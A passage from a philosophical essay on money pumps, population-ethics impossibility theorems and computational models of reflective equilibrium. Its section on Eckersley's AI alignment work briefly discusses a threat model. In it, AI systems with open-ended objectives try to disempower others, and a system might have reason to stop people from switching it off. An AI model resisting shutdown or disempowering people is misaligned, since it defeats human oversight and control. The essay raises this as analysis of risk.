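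The case for continuity is weaker still. Gustafsson finds only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument for it, and that argument assumes the other three axioms. So the threat of a sure loss gives the father who puts his daughter's health before any amount of comfort little reason to reconsider, though he may have other reasons.

### Whether a loss is a reason to change

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has asked why an incoherent person should mind being money-pumped. After three swaps, Rosa has the same holiday and $30 less. She is worse off by one of her preferences, since she prefers Wales to Wales with $30 less. But by her three other preferences, each swap left her better off. According to the argument, she should trust the first preference and revise the others. Grace asks why she shouldn't trust the other three and revise the first.

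Grace adds that a little incoherence may spread to other preferences. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, can trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without minding either trade. By repeating these trades they could lose any amount, so they seem to be indifferent between all sums of money, and perhaps between everything that money can buy. To such a person, becoming more coherent looks no better than becoming less coherent. Yet Grace observes that people do seem to become more coherent over time, and she wants to know why.

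The worry about spreading is less serious than it looks, because it assumes that indifference is transitive. The woman with the apples never said that she was indifferent between $1 and $2, and if asked directly, she will take the $2. We can infer that she is indifferent between them only by assuming transitivity, which is the axiom she violates.

Rosa also has a reason to trust the comparison that shows a loss. It concerns the same holiday at two prices, and nothing she cares about favours the higher one. By contrast, each swap made the holiday better in two respects and worse in a third, and her rule ignored how much worse, so she has her own grounds for suspecting the rule. Gustafsson would agree that the grounds must be hers, since he says that there is nothing irrational about losing money if one doesn't prefer to have it. The money pump only reveals a conflict between preferences she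 already has.

Another reply is that circular preferences can harm a person even without a trader, because she can waste time deliberating. Suppose Rosa is planning a holiday and prefers Iceland to Wales, Sicily to Iceland, and Wales to Sicily. Each time she settles on one, she remembers that she prefers another, and the evening passes without her booking anything. This gives her a reason to break the circle when she has to decide, but she may not need to change her preferences to do so, because she could draw lots.

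Carlsmith raises a broader doubt about whether people who think there are no moral truths independent of what anyone values have reason to make their values systematic. They could instead do whatever seems most sensible in each case. He considers two common reasons to systematize, that they simply want their values to be coherent and that they want to avoid money pumps, and is dissatisfied with both.

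Rosa could make her preferences perfectly transitive by attending only to cost. She would then be safe from the travel agent, but she would never again choose a holiday for its scenery. If she wants coherence for its own sake, that desire competes with everything else she cares about, and she needs a reason to put it first. If she wants it because incoherence loses her money and time, how much she should give up for it depends on how much she would otherwise lose. A modest adjustment to her rule is probably worth making, but it isn't worth giving up two of the three things she wants from a holiday to guard against a trader she will never meet.

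### Describing the outcomes more finely

Some philosophers would keep both Nora's preferences and the utility function by describing her outcomes more fully. If she takes L2 and draws ticket 1, she goes home with nothing after passing up a certain million. If she takes L4 and draws ticket 1, she goes home with nothing, as she was likely to anyway. She may feel far worse in the first case, and giving the two outcomes separate utilities removes the contradiction.

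*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* tests the proposal to count regret as part of the outcome with a case in which someone faces Allais's choices near the end of her life. The draw takes place after her death, the money goes to her children, and nobody tells them about the lotteries. No one will feel regret, yet she may still prefer the safe option. Schwarz would therefore include the risk in the outcome, as "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk". This describes what she cares about more accurately than adding regret does.

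The same method removes the circle from Rosa's preferences by treating "Wales when Sicily was the alternative" and "Wales when Iceland was the alternative" as different outcomes. More generally, a function that rewards only the complete history of what a person actually does, like the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's reward functions, makes any series of choices coherent. So the claim about idealised values needs some limit on how outcomes can be redescribed.

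*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that the principle of maximising expected utility rules out no behaviour by itself, and compares it to scientific theories that can be tested only together with other assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win, and the principle then rules out some moves. The book admits a more serious problem with measuring utilities by von Neumann's method, which requires gambles between any two outcomes. If one outcome is "Abbie gets the treat, and no chance was involved", then a coin toss that leads to that outcome is impossible, and so is any preference about it. Describing outcomes this finely therefore saves the utility function, but gives up the standard way of measuring it and the theorem that was supposed to guarantee it.

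John Broome proposed, as a limit, that two outcomes count as different only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, that outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. Under both rules, the mother with one treat can count fairness as part of the outcome. But Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to mind, for its own sake, having been pumped, since by then the better option is gone. Rosa therefore can't escape by saying she prefers Sicily to "Wales after being pumped".

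The limit makes coherence a real requirement again, but only by relying on a judgment about what people may reasonably care about, which Gustafsson admits goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. This is awkward for the view that a person's values are whatever she would reach by reflection, because someone would have to decide which of her concerns were reasonable before checking whether her reflected preferences were coherent. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* leaves that decision to the person. It notes that an inconsistent preference can always be turned into a consistent one that varies with time or circumstance, so her wishes about her own preferences must determine which variations count as hers and which as lapses. For example, a man who moves every few years, to the country for quiet and then back to the city for company, may think the moves are worth paying for, or he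 may wish that he could settle.

Legitimate redescription can fit even moral rules into a utility function. Suppose Ruth would refuse to kill one person even to stop a gang from killing five. If we describe outcomes only by the number of killings, she seems to prefer five killings to one. If we also include who did the killing, we can give −1 to each killing by someone else and −10 to each killing by Ruth. Refusing then scores −5 and killing scores −10, so she refuses. This redescription easily passes Broome's test, since hardly anyone thinks it irrational to care about not being a killer.

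But with these scores, Ruth would kill one person to prevent eleven killings by the gang. She would also kill one person now to prevent herself from killing two next year, which many people who accept such a rule would refuse to do. To represent their view, we would have to lower the score again for a killing meant to prevent other killings. And if Ruth would never kill, whatever was at stake, not killing must rank above everything else for her, as the daughter's health does for the father, and her preferences violate continuity.

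Some defenders of utility theory would allow any description but require the resulting function to be simple. This would exclude the trick with complete histories without anyone having to decide which descriptions are reasonable. Ruth does rather badly by that standard. Her rule takes three or four words to state, while the function needs a separate clause for each way a killing might happen, and nobody could write those clauses without consulting the rule.

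## Whether considered moral judgments can be made consistent

Rosa could blame her circular preferences among three holidays on the rule she had used to compare them. Some moral judgments conflict in a similar way, but each stays convincing after careful thought, and no missing fact would resolve the conflict. The best-known cases come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

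### The mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit published the paradox in 1984. Suppose a number can measure how good a life is for the person living it, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for her. Anna, who has settled her views on promises, now compares three populations:

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
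| A+ | 1,000 people at 100 and 1,000 at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 people at 70 | 140,000 | 70 |

She makes three judgments:

1. A+ is not worse than A.
2. B is better than A+.
3. A is better than B.

The first seems right because A+ has everyone in A, just as well off, plus a thousand people whose lives are worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives the same reason, that extra worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse. The second seems right because B has more total and average welfare, equally distributed. The third expresses Anna's view that a larger population doesn't make up for a worse life for everyone.

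If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment, that A+ is not worse than A. This derivation doesn't use completeness. But suppose Anna claims only that B is *not better* than A. Deriving a contradiction then requires completeness, to get from "A+ is not worse than A" to "A+ is at least as good as A". Since B is better than A+, it would follow that B is better than A, which Anna denies. Without completeness, she could avoid the contradiction by leaving A unranked against both A+ and B.

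She might decide that she was never very sure about A and B, since 70 is still a good life, but the same reasoning applies to B. Each round doubles the population by adding people at a fifth of the current welfare level, then puts everyone at 70% of the level before the round. After thirteen rounds, starting from A, there are 8,192,000 people with a welfare just below 1, and the first two judgments imply that this is better than A. Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the general result that, however many people have excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

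### Arrhenius's theorems

Someone who dislikes inequality might reject the first judgment, because A+ is unequal and A is not. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that replace such judgments with ones that are harder to reject. One of the simplest has four conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.
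- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone who already exists better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** For any group at a high level of welfare, there is some number of people at a low level such that putting everyone at a given level in between would be at least as good.
- **Quality.** Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, however large.

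Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, proves in three lines that no transitive ranking satisfies all four. With Anna's numbers, the proof goes like this:

| Population | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | |
| 1,000 at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | At least as good, by Dominance Addition |
| 1,001,000 at 2 | At least as good, by Inequality Aversion |
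| 1,001,000 at 3 | Better, by Egalitarian Dominance |

So a million or so people at 3 are better than a thousand at 100. A million is enough if Anna judges by total welfare, which rises from 1,101,000 to 2,002,000 when everyone moves to 2. If she cares more about the best-off, she may need a larger number, but Inequality Aversion guarantees that some number is enough. The same steps work from any starting population, so no number of excellent lives can satisfy Quality.

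Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion and would simply drop Quality. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore gives a theorem with a condition that even they might want to keep. It retains Egalitarian Dominance and adds four others:

- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living can outweigh a slight loss to one person.
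- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one well-off person can be outweighed by raising enough worse-off people to her new level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of people in torment such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

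Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by total welfare, violates the last condition. It implies that a population of a thousand people with welfare −100 and 200,001 people with welfare 1 is better than A. Arrhenius calls results like this the very repugnant conclusion.

The proof is longer, but it also builds a chain of comparisons that ends in a contradiction. Thomas found a mistake in it. He shows that the other four conditions imply only a slightly weaker conclusion, in which the people already there may depend on the number of terrible lives and how terrible they are. He thinks this is nearly as repugnant as the original.

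More information would not make the four conditions consistent. Arrow's theorem about combining rankings no longer applies if we can compare how much each person gains or loses, but Arrhenius's theorem holds even if we can measure everybody's welfare exactly, on a scale with a true zero, and compare it between people. Anna already has all the numbers in the tables. Learning what a life at 3 is like might make her more or less sure of Quality, but it would not remove the inconsistency.

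### From torture to a hangnail

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that chains like these show that "better than" is not transitive. One of Temkin's examples runs from torture to a hangnail. Suppose a year of torture has an intensity of 100. A pain that is 10% milder but lasts twice as long seems worse, and the same seems true each time the intensity falls by another 10% and the duration doubles. After 44 steps, the pain has an intensity below 1 and lasts about 17.6 trillion years. If "worse than" is transitive, this very long hangnail is worse than a year of torture. Temkin finds each step convincing but the conclusion incredible.

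Temkin explains the conflict by suggesting that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. For example, the inequality in A+ might count against it when compared with B, but not when compared with A, because relative to A the inequality comes only from adding people. According to Arrhenius, Temkin suggested that such arguments may be a "frontal assault on the intelligibility of consequentialist reasoning".

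The main defence of transitivity is that it is part of what "better than" means. John Broome has given this defence, and Arrhenius is inclined to accept it. If a series of measurements seemed to show that "taller than" is not transitive, people would conclude that one of the measurements was wrong. A defender of transitivity says the same about Temkin's judgments, but then has to say which one is wrong.

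Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that the chain may never reach the bottom. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve noticed in 2003 that Temkin assumes a series of ever milder pains will eventually get down to a hangnail. But their intensities could run 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25, always falling without ever reaching 50. Broome finds the same mistake in a 2016 argument of Parfit's, which goes straight from one equal population to a larger and slightly worse-off one.

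The chain of 44 steps avoids this mistake because each step cuts the pain by the same fraction. Broome replies to such chains that people confuse two claims. One is that, for any population, there is *some* small loss of welfare that enough extra people would outweigh. The other is that there is a fixed size of small loss that enough extra people would *always* outweigh. The chain depends on the second claim, and he doubts that people can tell it from the first by intuition.

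That warning about intuition is fair, but rejecting the second claim has odd results. If the break in Temkin's chain comes at an intensity of 50, then 64 years of pain at 53 are worse than any length of time at 48, even a billion years. Broome thinks the second claim should lose its attraction once people see that the chain can break, but many people comparing these two pains would probably still feel it.

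### What each way out costs

If Anna keeps transitivity and completeness, she has to give up one of her three judgments about A, A+ and B. She can give up any of them and still have a utility function, as three ways of scoring populations show:

| Score | A | A+ | B | Judgment lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100,000 | 120,000 | 140,000 | A is better than B. |
| Total welfare ÷ (number of people + 1,000) | 50 | 40 | 46.7 | A+ is not worse than A. |
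| Sum of each person's welfare squared | 10.0 million | 10.4 million | 9.8 million | B is better than A+. |

She could rank gambles by the expected value of whichever score she chose, so each one would give her coherent preferences.

Anna could accept the repugnant conclusion by using the first score, the simplest of the three. It satisfies all of Arrhenius's 2011 conditions except Weak Quality Addition, so she would also have to accept that enough lives barely worth living make up for any amount of torment.

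**Giving up mere addition.** When everyone is equally well off, the second score behaves as Broome describes. It would take 2,500 people at 70 to equal A, or 50,000 people at 51, but no number of people at 50 or below would be enough. So Anna can avoid the repugnant conclusion with a complete and precise ranking. But Broome considers only such populations, so he never has to rank A+, which the second score puts below A. Worse, adding one person at −100 to A gives 99,900 ÷ 2,001, or about 49.9, so the score ranks adding that person above adding the thousand people at 20. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

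No other score could avoid the problem entirely, because the four-condition theorem shows that any transitive ranking satisfying Egalitarian Dominance and Quality must violate Dominance Addition or Inequality Aversion.

**Giving up equality.** The third score favours people who are already well off so strongly that B comes last, although B has more welfare than A+ and shares it equally. Anna would still face the repugnant conclusion, since just over 1.1 million people at 3 would score higher than A. *Repugnant conclusions*, by Spears and Budolfson, cites a 1989 proof by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that any plausible ranking either implies the repugnant conclusion or violates one of two conditions, Mere Addition and Non-Antiegalitarianism.

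**Leaving some populations unranked.** Suppose Anna ranks one population at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both of the first two scores. B is then better than A+, but A is unranked against both. She keeps her first two judgments but replaces "A is better than B" with the weaker "B is not better than A". She no longer has a single utility function, just as Leila had none for her two careers.

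Parfit favoured a solution of this kind near the end of his life. He thought that populations with very different qualities of life are often only imprecisely comparable. Fanciullo argues that Parfit's view still implies another version of the repugnant conclusion. Broome objects that incomparability doesn't help avoid the repugnant conclusion, because that conclusion is false only if no number of lives barely worth living is better than A, and a complete ranking can also meet that condition. He is right about the repugnant conclusion, but incomparability does help with A+, because Anna no longer has to call it worse than A. It still doesn't satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions, since his proofs don't assume completeness. The Quality condition requires some population of excellent lives to be *at least as good* as any number of lives barely worth living, and Anna now says only that it is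 not worse.

**Putting excellent lives first.** Anna could hold that any number of excellent lives, even one, outweighs any number of mediocre ones, as the father puts his daughter's health before any amount of comfort. Thornley, in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, notes that Arrhenius's theorems assume a finite series of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. If Anna denies this, a ranking like hers can satisfy all the compelling conditions. But everything people do could lead to more than one population, and Thornley proves amended theorems about such risks that don't need the assumption. Even if her view survived those theorems, her ranking, like the father's, could not be represented by giving each population a single number.

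If Anna gave up transitivity, she could keep all three judgments about populations, but no utility function or set of them could represent her view. She also still wouldn't know what to do. Arrhenius has restated his theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without mentioning transitivity, and the result is a moral dilemma in which every available action is forbidden. Anna would therefore have to give up her belief that some action is always permitted, which she holds as firmly as her judgments about populations.

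### Where specialists stand

*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a theory of population ethics can be minimally adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Its 29 signatories, including Broome, Ng, Gustafsson and Tarsney, also wrote that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in the field.

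The signatories agreed for different reasons. Some think the repugnant conclusion is true, some are unsure, some think it would not matter much if it were true, and some think it makes no sense. So the statement shows that a good number of specialists, after years of thought, no longer treat one of the conflicting judgments as fixed, but not that they have agreed on a replacement. Because people chose whether to sign, the statement is also not a survey, and neither Arrhenius nor Temkin signed it.

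Work on avoiding the conclusion has continued, and Broome published *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) four years after he signed the statement. Its full title claims to do so "without dropping standard axioms in population economics". If it succeeds, it must still violate at least one of the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems, because the theorems apply to every ranking of the kind they describe. Such work can still show that the condition a person has to give up is less important than it looked.

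### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies these results to AI systems. A system that helps to allocate doctors' time, for example, has to trade off the length, quality and number of people's lives. If its objective is a complete ranking of outcomes, the ranking must violate some condition that people find compelling, even if the system learned it from human feedback. Eckersley therefore recommends using uncertain objectives in high-stakes settings, and describes two ways to do so.

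The first is to leave some outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two pairs in a cycle must be left unranked. Suppose Anna's AI left only A and B unranked. It would still judge B better than A+, and A+ at least as good as A, so by transitivity it would have to rank B above A. It therefore has to leave another pair unranked, as Anna did with A and A+.

The second is to give probabilities to different complete rankings. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of n judgments, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Each of Anna's judgments holds on two of her three scores and fails on the third. If the AI gives each score a probability of one third, each judgment therefore has a one-third probability of being violated, which is exactly Eckersley's limit.

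The AI still has to act. If it always picks the option more likely to be better, it will choose A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, because each choice has a two-thirds probability of being the better one. This is the cycle Anna started with. Averaging the three scores would avoid the cycle, but it would give the AI a utility function after all and raise the same problem of scale as averaging Karim's two. Eckersley prefers other rules, such as asking for supervision unless one option is clearly more likely to be best, or choosing at random among options that are likely enough to be best. He admits that any rule will sometimes violate a condition, but thinks random choices at least won't violate the same one every time.

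Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the exception in the second may cover many cases. People who can switch a system off threaten nearly any objective it might have, so a system that is unsure whether A or B is better could still have a reason to stop them.

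The theorems show that a ranking must violate some condition, but they do not by themselves support an uncertain objective. A designer confident that total utilitarianism is true could accept the violation and build a system with no uncertainty. Eckersley needs the further premise that nobody should be so confident. He supplies it by saying that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine when people are so unsure and divided about which condition to give up. This is a good argument for caution now, but it depends on current opinion, which reflection might change.

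Arrhenius also goes further than his proof when he says it seems to force us to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. The proof shows that at least one of the conditions is false, but the others may be consistent with each other, as total utilitarianism shows. Anna may find on reflection that she is less sure of one condition than of the rest and give it up, just as Savage decided which of his two choices to change. The theorems don't rule that out, but they don't guarantee that another careful person would give up the same condition.

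## Whether reflection converges in formal models

Arguments about where reflection leads usually rest on imagined cases, like the novel that turns its readers into egoists. Some philosophers have instead written reflective equilibrium as a computer procedure and run it many thousands of times to see how often it gives the same answer.

### Reflective equilibrium as an algorithm

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives the best-developed procedure. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic, including their negations, and a fixed network of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. Her theory, T, is a smaller set of sentences that serve as her principles. The theory must be consistent. Her commitments may imply a contradiction, but they can't include both a sentence and its negation.

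Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good her state of mind is. Account, A, measures how closely her commitments match what her theory implies. Systematicity, S, is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness, F, measures how far she has kept the commitments she began with, C₀. The overall score is

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A·A(C, T) + α_S·S(T) + α_F·F(C | C₀),

where the three weights are not negative and add up to 1. Each measure has the form 1 − x², and x is a shortfall:

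| Measure | Shortfall x |
|---|---|
| Account | Count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has no view. Divide by the number of sentences in the pool, ignoring negations. |
| Systematicity | The number of principles minus 1, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. |
| Faithfulness | The number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences in the pool, ignoring negations. |

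She first picks the theory that gives the highest Z with her present commitments. Then she keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest Z with it. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. When several options tie for the highest Z, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

### A run with seven sentences

Suppose Anna has dealt with promises and next examines the ethics of lying. The pool contains two principles and five verdicts, and the table shows what each principle implies.

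| Verdict | "Lying is always wrong" | "Always cause the least suffering" |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to tell a lie that affects nobody's suffering. | Yes | No implication |
| It is wrong to tell a dying man a comforting lie. | Yes | No |
| It is wrong to swindle a pensioner by lying. | Yes | Yes |
| It is permissible to lie to a murderer to save his victim. | No | Yes |
| It is wrong to beat a dog for fun. | No implication | Yes |

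At first, Anna accepts all five verdicts and has no view on the principles. Beisbart and colleagues work through an example with this structure, using symbols instead of sentences, and set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Two theories tie for best at the first step. One combines the suffering principle with the verdict on harmless lies, and the other combines the lying principle with the verdict on the dog. Say chance picks the first. It contradicts one of Anna's commitments, about the dying man, and implies two things on which she has no view, namely that the suffering principle is true and the lying principle false. The shortfall in account is therefore (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/7, which makes A = 0.9478. Two principles imply seven sentences, so S = 1 − (1/7)² = 0.9796. She hasn't changed any commitments yet, so F = 1. Then

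Z = 0.35 × 0.9478 + 0.55 × 0.9796 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9705.

The rest of the run goes like this:

| Step | What Anna changes | Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She adopts the suffering principle and the verdict on harmless lies as her theory. | 0.9705 |
| 2 | She accepts everything the theory implies, so she now thinks the comforting lie is not wrong. | 0.9867 |
| 3 | She drops the verdict on harmless lies from her theory. | 0.9908 |
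| 4 | She stops having a view on harmless lies. | 0.9918 |
| 5 and 6 | Nothing. | 0.9918 |

She adopts the verdict on harmless lies as a principle and drops it two steps later because of the square in 1 − x², which means that a mismatch lowers the score more when the fit is already poor. Leaving the verdict out at the first step would have lowered the account part of the score by 0.030 and raised the systematicity part by only 0.011. By the third step, leaving it out lowers the account part by only 0.007.

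If the random choice had been the other theory, Anna would have ended up believing that lying is always wrong, even to a murderer, and she would have had no view on beating dogs. That end point also scores 0.9918. Starting from the same opinions and following the same method, she would have reached the opposite conclusion about two of the five cases.

A thoughtful person would not be happy with either result. When Anna reflected on promises, she rewrote her principle to allow for an emergency, but here she can only choose sentences from the pool, which has no principle that forbids lying except to save a life. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a similar example about runaway trolleys. Someone begins by thinking that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, but that nobody may push a man in front of it. He ends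 by accepting that one must never kill one person to save five, so he no longer thinks the bystander may divert the trolley. The pool had no principle that distinguished the two cases. Some of the disagreement between end points in these models may therefore come from a shortage of good principles.

### Why every run stops

The pool is finite, so Anna has only finitely many possible states of mind. Because she makes a change only when it raises Z, she can never return to a state she has left, and must eventually stop changing.

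The state Anna stops in may not be the best one. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compares the possible states to the squares of a chessboard, with the commitments and the theory as the two coordinates. At each step, she considers only the squares in her current row or column. If none of them has a higher score, she stops, even if she could reach a better square by changing her commitments and her theory together.

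Beisbart and colleagues therefore distinguish end points from full equilibria. A full equilibrium has the highest possible score given the initial commitments, and Anna's commitments in it are exactly what her theory implies. In 500 runs from random starting points on the seven-sentence network, 95% of end points had the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

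The proof that every run stops depends on the pool, the arguments and the weights all staying fixed, so it gives little support to the claim that people's reflection reaches an end point. A person can always hear a new argument or come to care more about simplicity.

The result also depends heavily on the weights. Carlsmith pointed out that someone has to decide how much simple principles should count against judgments about cases, and in this model that means setting three weights. Suppose Anna gave faithfulness no weight. Any single sentence, taken as a theory together with everything it implies, would then get a perfect score of 1. She would have fourteen perfect states, one for each of the seven sentences and one for each negation, and in one of them her only principle would be that beating a dog for fun is not wrong. These states are equally coherent, so she would have to use her initial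 opinions to choose between them.

### How often the answer is unique

Freivogel used the model to test the complaint that reflective equilibrium can lead people to any position. He generated 13,000 random networks, each with seven sentences and between five and eight arguments, and gave each network two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. He set the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, after searching for weights that often led to full equilibrium. He counted only full equilibria as results.

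| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many starting points led to at least one full equilibrium? | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| How many of those led to only one? | 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| When both starting points in a network led to only one, how often was it the same one? | 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%) |

So each person usually had one answer, but it usually differed from another person's. A single person's answer could vary only through the random choice between tied options. Real people's reflection can also depend on the order in which they hear arguments, as Leila's depends on when she reads the memoir, so 77% is probably too high for them. Freivogel also expects unique answers to become rarer as the number of sentences grows.

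Agreement increased even though most pairs didn't reach the same answer. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both sets without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. The average score on a measure of similarity, which also counts how many sentences two people disagree about, rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

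Many of the random starting points contained hidden contradictions, and a set of views that contradicts itself can't be compatible with any other. Reflection removes those contradictions, so part of the rise in compatibility came from people making their own views consistent, without moving towards each other's. The increase in similarity doesn't have this problem, but it is smaller.

Freivogel thinks the shared preference for simple theories explains most of the agreement, since it rules out many of the theories people might otherwise adopt. Results with other weights support him: 57% of pairs ended up compatible when systematicity had a weight of 0.55, but only 23% did when systematicity had 0.10 and faithfulness had 0.44. But both people in each pair had the same weights and accepted the same arguments, so a philosopher who loves simple principles and one who distrusts them might well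 agree less than these pairs did.

In a second experiment, Freivogel ran the model on 30 networks from every possible set of initial commitments, 2,186 in each network. In a typical network, 870 of these sets led to full equilibria, but only to 22 different ones. Yet in all 30 networks, every sentence appeared in at least one full equilibrium and its negation in another. A person could therefore reach either answer to any question in the pool, given suitable starting opinions.

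### Changing the details

Freivogel and Cacean tested how much such results depend on the details of the model. They compared the original model with three variants. One used 1 − x in place of 1 − x², one let people change their view of only one sentence at a time, and one did both. Using 36 combinations of weights and pools of six to nine sentences, not counting negations, they tested 576,000 set-ups.

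They found that 58% of the set-ups had more than one state with the highest possible score. This is compatible with Freivogel's 77%, because a person may be able to reach only one of several best states, and because he counted only full equilibria. But it shows that several states often tie for best by the standard of a good equilibrium, even before anyone starts reflecting.

The variants also differed in how many of their distinct end points had the highest possible score. In the original model, 76% did. When people could change only one sentence at a time, the figure fell to 33%, and it fell further as the pools grew. This is worrying because real people reconsider their opinions one or a few at a time.

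Full equilibria were rare, making up about 9% of end points in the original model and between 5% and 24% across the variants. The much better results in the 2021 paper came from a single small network and, in the first experiment, a single choice of weights. Freivogel and Cacean concluded that no variant was best overall and that a model's performance depends heavily on its setup.

In the versions with 1 − x, a tiny change in the weights can change which states are best. If account has slightly more weight than faithfulness, every best state has commitments that match its theory perfectly, whereas if faithfulness has slightly more, every best state keeps all the initial commitments. In this model, DePaul's disagreement with more conservative philosophers about how much reflection may change could therefore depend only on which of these two weights is slightly larger.

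All these pools are tiny. One reconstruction of a famous article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, and considering every possible set of commitments would mean comparing about 850 billion sets at each step. Nobody knows whether the results would hold for a pool of 25 sentences.

### Ten people thinking separately

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions. A person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of answers that may differ from the central case before the rule no longer applies.

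Suppose Petra and Jonas want to know which promises are binding, and they ask four yes-or-no questions about each one. Did the person say it aloud? Did she make it freely? Did the other person understand it? Did she put it in writing? Their central case is an ordinary spoken promise, YYYN, and their rule counts a promise as binding if it differs from that case in at most one answer. Then they consider a promise that someone made freely in a letter and the recipient understood, NYYY. It seems binding to both of them, but the rule excludes it because two answers differ.

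Petra moves the central case to YYYY, a promise that is both spoken and written. Jonas moves it to NYYN, a promise made with a nod. Either change brings the letter within the rule, and both are as small as possible. But a promise made with a nod under threat, NNYN, is binding under Jonas's rule and not under Petra's. If they consider that case next and neither has an intuition about it, each will follow their own rule.

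People in the model can also respond to a conflict by changing the tolerance, ignoring the intuition or postponing the case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the procedure so that each person always reaches an equilibrium. They ran it with groups of ten people who didn't talk to each other, using cases with five features, and counted how many different equilibria each group reached.

When people began with different rules, the average was close to ten. Starting everyone with the same rule helped them converge, but they diverged more as they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule gave them another chance to revise the rule differently. Giving everyone's intuitions a common basis, by making one feature necessary for a case to seem acceptable, helped only when few cases prompted intuitions.

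Groups came close to a single equilibrium only when their members had the same starting rule, way of handling conflicts, ranking of features by importance, number of intuitions and order of cases. Since real people never share all this, Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that communities that do agree probably do so because their members influence one another.

They expected agreement to be even harder in a more realistic model, but removing one of their simplifications would probably make it easier. In their model, a person can never reconsider a case she has accepted or rejected, so an early accident constrains everything she does later. If Jonas could go back after seeing that his rule makes a nod given under threat binding, he might well adopt Petra's. The model also treats two equilibria as different even if they disagree about only a few of the 32 possible cases. By Freivogel's measures,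 such a pair would be close to agreement, which partly explains why his results seem more hopeful.

### Stable beliefs without a utility function

None of these models could show that reflection ends in a utility function, because the people in them accept or reject sentences and have no preferences between gambles. Anna's final state includes the principle that one should always cause the least suffering. But that state doesn't determine whether she would accept a small chance of terrible suffering to avoid a mild pain that is otherwise certain, so nobody could derive utilities from it.

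One could add sentences about preferences to the pool, such as "the clarinet is better than the law", "the law is better than the clarinet" and "they are equally good". But if Leila has no view on any of the three and her theory implies none of them, the formula for account deducts nothing. She could reach a full equilibrium and still have her preferential gap. Adding arguments that force her to accept one of the three would close the gap, but then completeness would be an assumption of the model, not a result of her reflection.

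The score Z ranks Anna's states of mind by how well each one fits together. It doesn't rank outcomes in the world by her preferences, so it isn't a utility function, even though she always tries to raise it.

### Choosing a worldview

Economists have instead started by assuming that people have utility functions and can choose which one to have. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri and two co-authors, describes people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When a person considers changing her worldview, she judges her future partly by her current worldview and partly by the one she would adopt. A trait called mindset flexibility determines the balance between the two.

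In a simplified example of how this affects convergence, Teresa is ambitious and wonders whether to adopt a contemplative outlook, which would lead her to live differently.

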